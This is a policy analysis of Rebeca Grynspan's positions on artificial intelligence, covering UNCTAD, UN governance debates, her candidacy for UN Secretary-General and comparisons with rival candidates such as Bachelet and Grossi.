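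The data governance group has a clearer mandate than the facility, but it had produced little by the spring of 2026. Its job is to discuss basic principles for data, ways to connect national systems, and how to share the benefits of data and move it safely across borders. It was due to report to the General Assembly in 2026. UNCTAD's speech opening the CSTD's session that April described the mandate but cited no agreed principles or recommendations. Agreement is difficult because some governments want data to flow freely, some put privacy first, and others want to keep data at home so that local firms can profit from it.

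### The American objection

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI. He argued for national sovereignty rather than bureaucratic management. The United States also dissociated itself from parts of a UN text on the information society, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*, though that dispute was about digital policy more broadly.

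The case for this position is practical as well as political. AI changes quickly, while negotiations among nearly 200 governments take a long time. A speaker from Silicon Valley warned the Global Dialogue that rules could be outdated by the time governments had finished them. Separate national rules also let countries try different approaches and learn from one another's mistakes.

Supporters of a UN role reply that AI crosses borders and affects people everywhere. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence warned that without cooperation, countries could compete by lowering their standards for safety and rights. It also argued that people affected by a technology should have a meaningful say in decisions about it. Guterres said the Dialogue would complement the work of groups such as the OECD and the G7, and promised that "every country will have a seat at the table of AI."

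The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The Dialogue cannot control anyone, and compatible data rules would leave national laws in place. But UNCTAD's proposal for mandatory disclosure, backed by fines and limits on deployment, would bind American companies if enough governments adopted it. They could do so without US consent, as the European Union did with its own AI law. However, the EU is a rich market of about 450 million people with a shared legislature, while most developing countries would first have to agree on a common rule with their neighbours.

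## What has she said about AI as a candidate for UN Secretary-General?

Costa Rica's government announced Grynspan's candidacy on 8 October 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Rebeca Grynspan Would Lead the United Nations*, and formally nominated her on 3 March 2026. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the Security Council's recommendation. A recommendation needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. The Security Council tests support in straw polls, which are informal secret ballots where members mark each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion".

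In the tenth poll, on 30 November 2026, Grynspan led with 11 votes to encourage and 4 to discourage, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). That is more support than she needs, but two of the votes against her came from permanent members, either of which could block her. Her closest rival is now Lana Nusseibeh, an Emirati diplomat who entered late. Nusseibeh had 8 votes to encourage and 5 to discourage, and only one of those 5 came from a permanent member. The Council had not chosen anyone by 4 December. According to the Associated Press's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), some diplomats speculate that a UN under-secretary-general could act as caretaker if there is no successor when Guterres's term ends on 31 December.

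AI has been a small part of Grynspan's campaign. Her three priorities are peacemaking, reform of the UN and cooperation on the future, and most of what she says about AI comes under the third. When she spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations on 28 October, the moderator opened by quoting her September essay in *The Economist* on the UN's absence from peace talks. The three takeaways the Council later published were about negotiation, development aid and UN reform.

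### Spreading AI faster

Grynspan (2026) included a four-sentence paragraph on AI in *A New Vision for the United Nations*, the vision statement setting out her plans as a candidate. She wrote that AI is moving faster than any technology in history and is changing economies, armed forces, information and work. She said the UN should engage with the people at the "pioneering edge" of this change, and that it should speed up AI's diffusion so that digital divides do not grow and young people, communities and governments can benefit.

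This is the central idea of her UNCTAD speeches, without the detail. Her examples in 2025, such as the farmer with no connection, each described a problem that a government or lender could fix. That year she also told GZERO Media that the world needed "inclusion by design", with financing and investment as well as aid. The vision statement doesn't say what is limiting the use of AI in poor countries or who should pay to spread it.

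Its chapter on the future closes with a passage on technology, covering energy and medicine as well as AI, in which Grynspan asks whether abundance will be shared by all or become humanity's deepest divide. She writes that the UN's task is to make sure that humanity benefits: "Not to control the future. Not to slow it down." Applied to AI, the passage rules out a UN campaign to pause or slow its development.

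The passage is less clear about regulation. Governments can make companies publish how their systems work without much effect on the pace of research. But a rule that keeps a model off the market until it passes a safety test does slow research down, and some people want such rules for that reason. Grynspan doesn't say whether she would support such a rule.

She said little more about AI when the General Assembly questioned her for three hours on 22 April. According to the United Nations' *Interactive dialogue with Ms. Rebeca Grynspan Mayufis*, she named it once, in her opening statement, in a list of changes that also included trade and clean technology. As an example of a problem that no country can face alone, she said that an algorithm created in one country "reshapes lives in every other". No government or civil society group that spoke asked her about AI. The UN's transcripts are unofficial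 and come from speech recognition software, so occasional words may be wrong.

She repeated some of her UNCTAD argument in her answers that day. When Djibouti asked about jobs, she said that the digital agenda should increase productivity and production as well as consumption. She told South Africa's representative that African countries could add value to the natural resources that frontier technologies need. She wants developing countries to be producers, as she did in 2024, but in April she made the point about minerals and digital business rather than AI.

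### What happened to the argument about concentration?

At UNCTAD, Grynspan started from the fact that a few firms and countries hold most of what it takes to build AI, which worried her. Her vision statement leaves this out. She mentions concentration only once, when she describes 1945 as a time when "state capacity was concentrated in a few hands", and she says that world is gone. She argues that countries, regional organizations, companies and civil society can all do much more now, so the UN should work with them. This is compatible with her earlier argument, since a country can have a capable government and good universities and still be unable to train a leading AI model.

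On 23 July, Bloomberg journalists questioned six candidates in the General Assembly Hall. They asked what a Secretary-General should do about powerful private companies, which now make many of the world's most important decisions. According to the United Nations' *UN Town Hall*, a transcript of the event, Grynspan answered with "polylateralism", which means bringing companies, scientists and civil society into discussions alongside governments. She wanted civil society there because AI raises questions of human rights and regulation, and she praised Guterres for bringing scientists together on the subject.

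She discussed how to include the companies but didn't say whether they have too much power. She had only a minute, and she spent part of it on how the UN could use AI itself. Still, she used to have a short answer to this question, with figures, and this time she mentioned neither those figures nor UNCTAD's proposal for mandatory disclosure by AI companies.

The vision statement, the April dialogue and the town hall also contain no mention of the shared computing facility or of the 118 countries missing from early talks on AI governance. In October, Grynspan told the Council on Foreign Relations that responsibility for international development policy lay with institutions such as the World Bank, and that UN agencies could help countries build their own capacity. She gave the example of UNCTAD's work on digital customs systems in more than 100 countries and territories. A programme to train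 officials to use AI would follow that model, but the shared facility would fit awkwardly with it because it would be an international network of data centres.

One explanation is that the head of UNCTAD is expected to side with developing countries, while a Secretary-General has to work with all 193 member states and cannot be appointed if any permanent member of the Security Council objects. Two of the permanent members, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI companies. The United States rejects centralized international control of AI, so it would have little reason to object to a candidate who says the UN's task is "not to control the future".

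There is no evidence that Grynspan made that calculation, though it would be a sensible one. A vision statement has to cover everything the UN does, and hers also omits much of her UNCTAD work on trade. Nothing indicates that AI explains the votes against her, although the Associated Press lists it among the subjects on which the five permanent members disagree.

### AI inside the UN

As a candidate, Grynspan has mainly added a call for the UN to use AI in its own work. In the vision statement, she calls for AI-assisted analysis to spot risks of conflict before they escalate, and says the UN should treat such tools "not as experiments but as core operational assets". She also makes AI and data analysis a "critical component" of her plans to reform UN operations, so that help is faster and better targeted. At the town hall, she suggested using technology to protect women in crisis areas but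 did not explain how.

Such an early-warning system might go through news reports, satellite images, food prices and displacement records, and flag places where violence seems likely. It could cover far more material than a small team of analysts, but it could also raise false alarms or miss a crisis in a region that produces little data. Governments also rarely like being told that their country is close to war. Grynspan doesn't say who would check the results or which member states would see them.

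Her account of how the UN fails also suggests that better prediction would be of limited help. In April she told the United Nations General Assembly that staff in the field often know when a conflict is developing, and that systematic human rights violations are often the best indicator. She complained that headquarters can become a "wall" between those staff and the member states. If warnings already exist but don't reach the member states, using AI to produce more of them won't solve the problem. Her plan for a small mediation team in the Secretary-General's office does more to address it than her plans for AI.

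The case for using AI in routine work is stronger. The UN is short of money and cutting posts, and it translates, summarizes and files an enormous number of documents. Savings on this work would be useful even if the early-warning tools worked less well than hoped.

### Has she explained what AI would do for development?

Two policy research groups, the Center for Policy Dialogue and Southern Voice, write that Grynspan acknowledges the growing importance of AI but "has not addressed how [AI and other digital technologies] may shape development outcomes". They wrote the development section of the *Policy Profile*, which assesses her on nine subjects. 1 for 8 Billion, a campaign for a more open selection process, produced the profile with PassBlue and 15 NGOs.

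This is slightly too harsh as a description of her campaign. She has said that AI could widen the gap between countries if it spreads too slowly, which is a claim about development outcomes. She has also said that the digital economy lets talented people compete wherever they live. But she gave each point only one sentence, and the critics are right that she hasn't explained how either would happen. She doesn't say which jobs AI might create or destroy in poor countries, or how a government that spends more on debt than on schools could pay for AI.

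The criticism is wrong as a description of her career, because UNCTAD's 2025 report was about this subject. The profile says it draws on candidates' public statements as well as their campaign material, so the critics could have taken her speeches on the report into account. Another section of the profile is more favorable and says she has consistently presented technological change as part of development.

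The development section also says that Grynspan has named three priorities for AI governance, but it gives only one, "bridging the global digital divide", and doesn't say where she listed them. The phrase is not in her vision statement, the April dialogue or the town hall, though she was already making the same point at UNCTAD. Elsewhere in the profile, two civil society networks report that she wants help from groups like theirs on "responsible AI", but they don't present this as one of the three priorities.

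### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

As a candidate, Grynspan has addressed military questions that were outside her job at UNCTAD. In her vision statement, she lists autonomous systems and cyber capabilities among the new technologies that "create risks our frameworks were not built to handle". Autonomous systems include weapons that can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. She says the UN must help craft responses, but doesn't say whether she wants a treaty, a ban on some weapons or a rule that a human must always make the decision to kill.

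Her answer on nuclear weapons may indicate how she would approach autonomous weapons. In April, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons asked how she would work towards a world without them. She said the Secretary-General's voice was important, but that member states led on disarmament. If she takes the same view of autonomous weapons, she would encourage governments to negotiate and leave the terms to them.

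She is a little more specific about cyberattacks, writing that attacks on hospitals, power grids and financial systems are now frequent and that diplomacy is falling further behind the threat. She proposes that the UN provide a space for dialogue. She doesn't mention that AI can help attackers find weaknesses in software, or help defenders fix them first.

In the vision statement, the April dialogue and the town hall, Grynspan does not mention people losing control of advanced AI systems, or terrorists or governments using AI to make biological weapons. She does discuss synthetic biology and warns that the agreements restraining biological weapons are under pressure. She comes closest to a general warning when she says that technology is crossing "awesome, but possibly perilous, frontiers".

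Her silence on these risks doesn't show that she thinks they are small, because nobody asked her about them in April and the question in July was about companies. But she chose the contents of the vision statement herself, and it mentions outer space, organized crime and human enhancement but not these risks.

The omission is important because she wants AI to spread faster. Crop forecasts and tools for reading X-rays can go to every country with little danger, but attackers would benefit as much as anyone from the spread of a model that can find serious flaws in banking software. Grynspan's examples at UNCTAD were all harmless tools, and she may have only those in mind. As Secretary-General she would have to say what limits there should be on AI's spread, or at least who should decide them.

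### How her rivals compare

At the town hall, two other candidates were clearer than Grynspan about rules. Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, wanted the UN to work out which technologies need global governance, with clear rules that governments and companies must follow. Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana's ambassador to the UN, said young people feared that AI would take their jobs and kill their creativity, and called for all 193 member states to agree on a governance framework. Neither said what the rules should contain. Nusseibeh was not among the six candidates on stage.

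Rafael Grossi of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gave the most detailed answer, partly because the moderators asked only him about autonomous weapons. They asked Grynspan about trade. Grossi told the United Nations audience that nuclear-style verification of such weapons "would be an illusion", although some people want an "IAEA for AI" and he might have been expected to like the idea. His inspectors track physical material, so they can compare the uranium a country declares with what is actually there. Software can be copied, and companies develop it under many legal systems.

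The objection is weaker for the largest AI models, because training them takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which inspectors could in principle count. It is strong for weapons, because a drone can run all the AI it needs on one small processor.

Grossi proposed that governments and AI developers agree on rules of behaviour that would keep a human in the loop without stifling innovation. His approach to the companies is similar to Grynspan's, but he specified human oversight as something the talks should protect.
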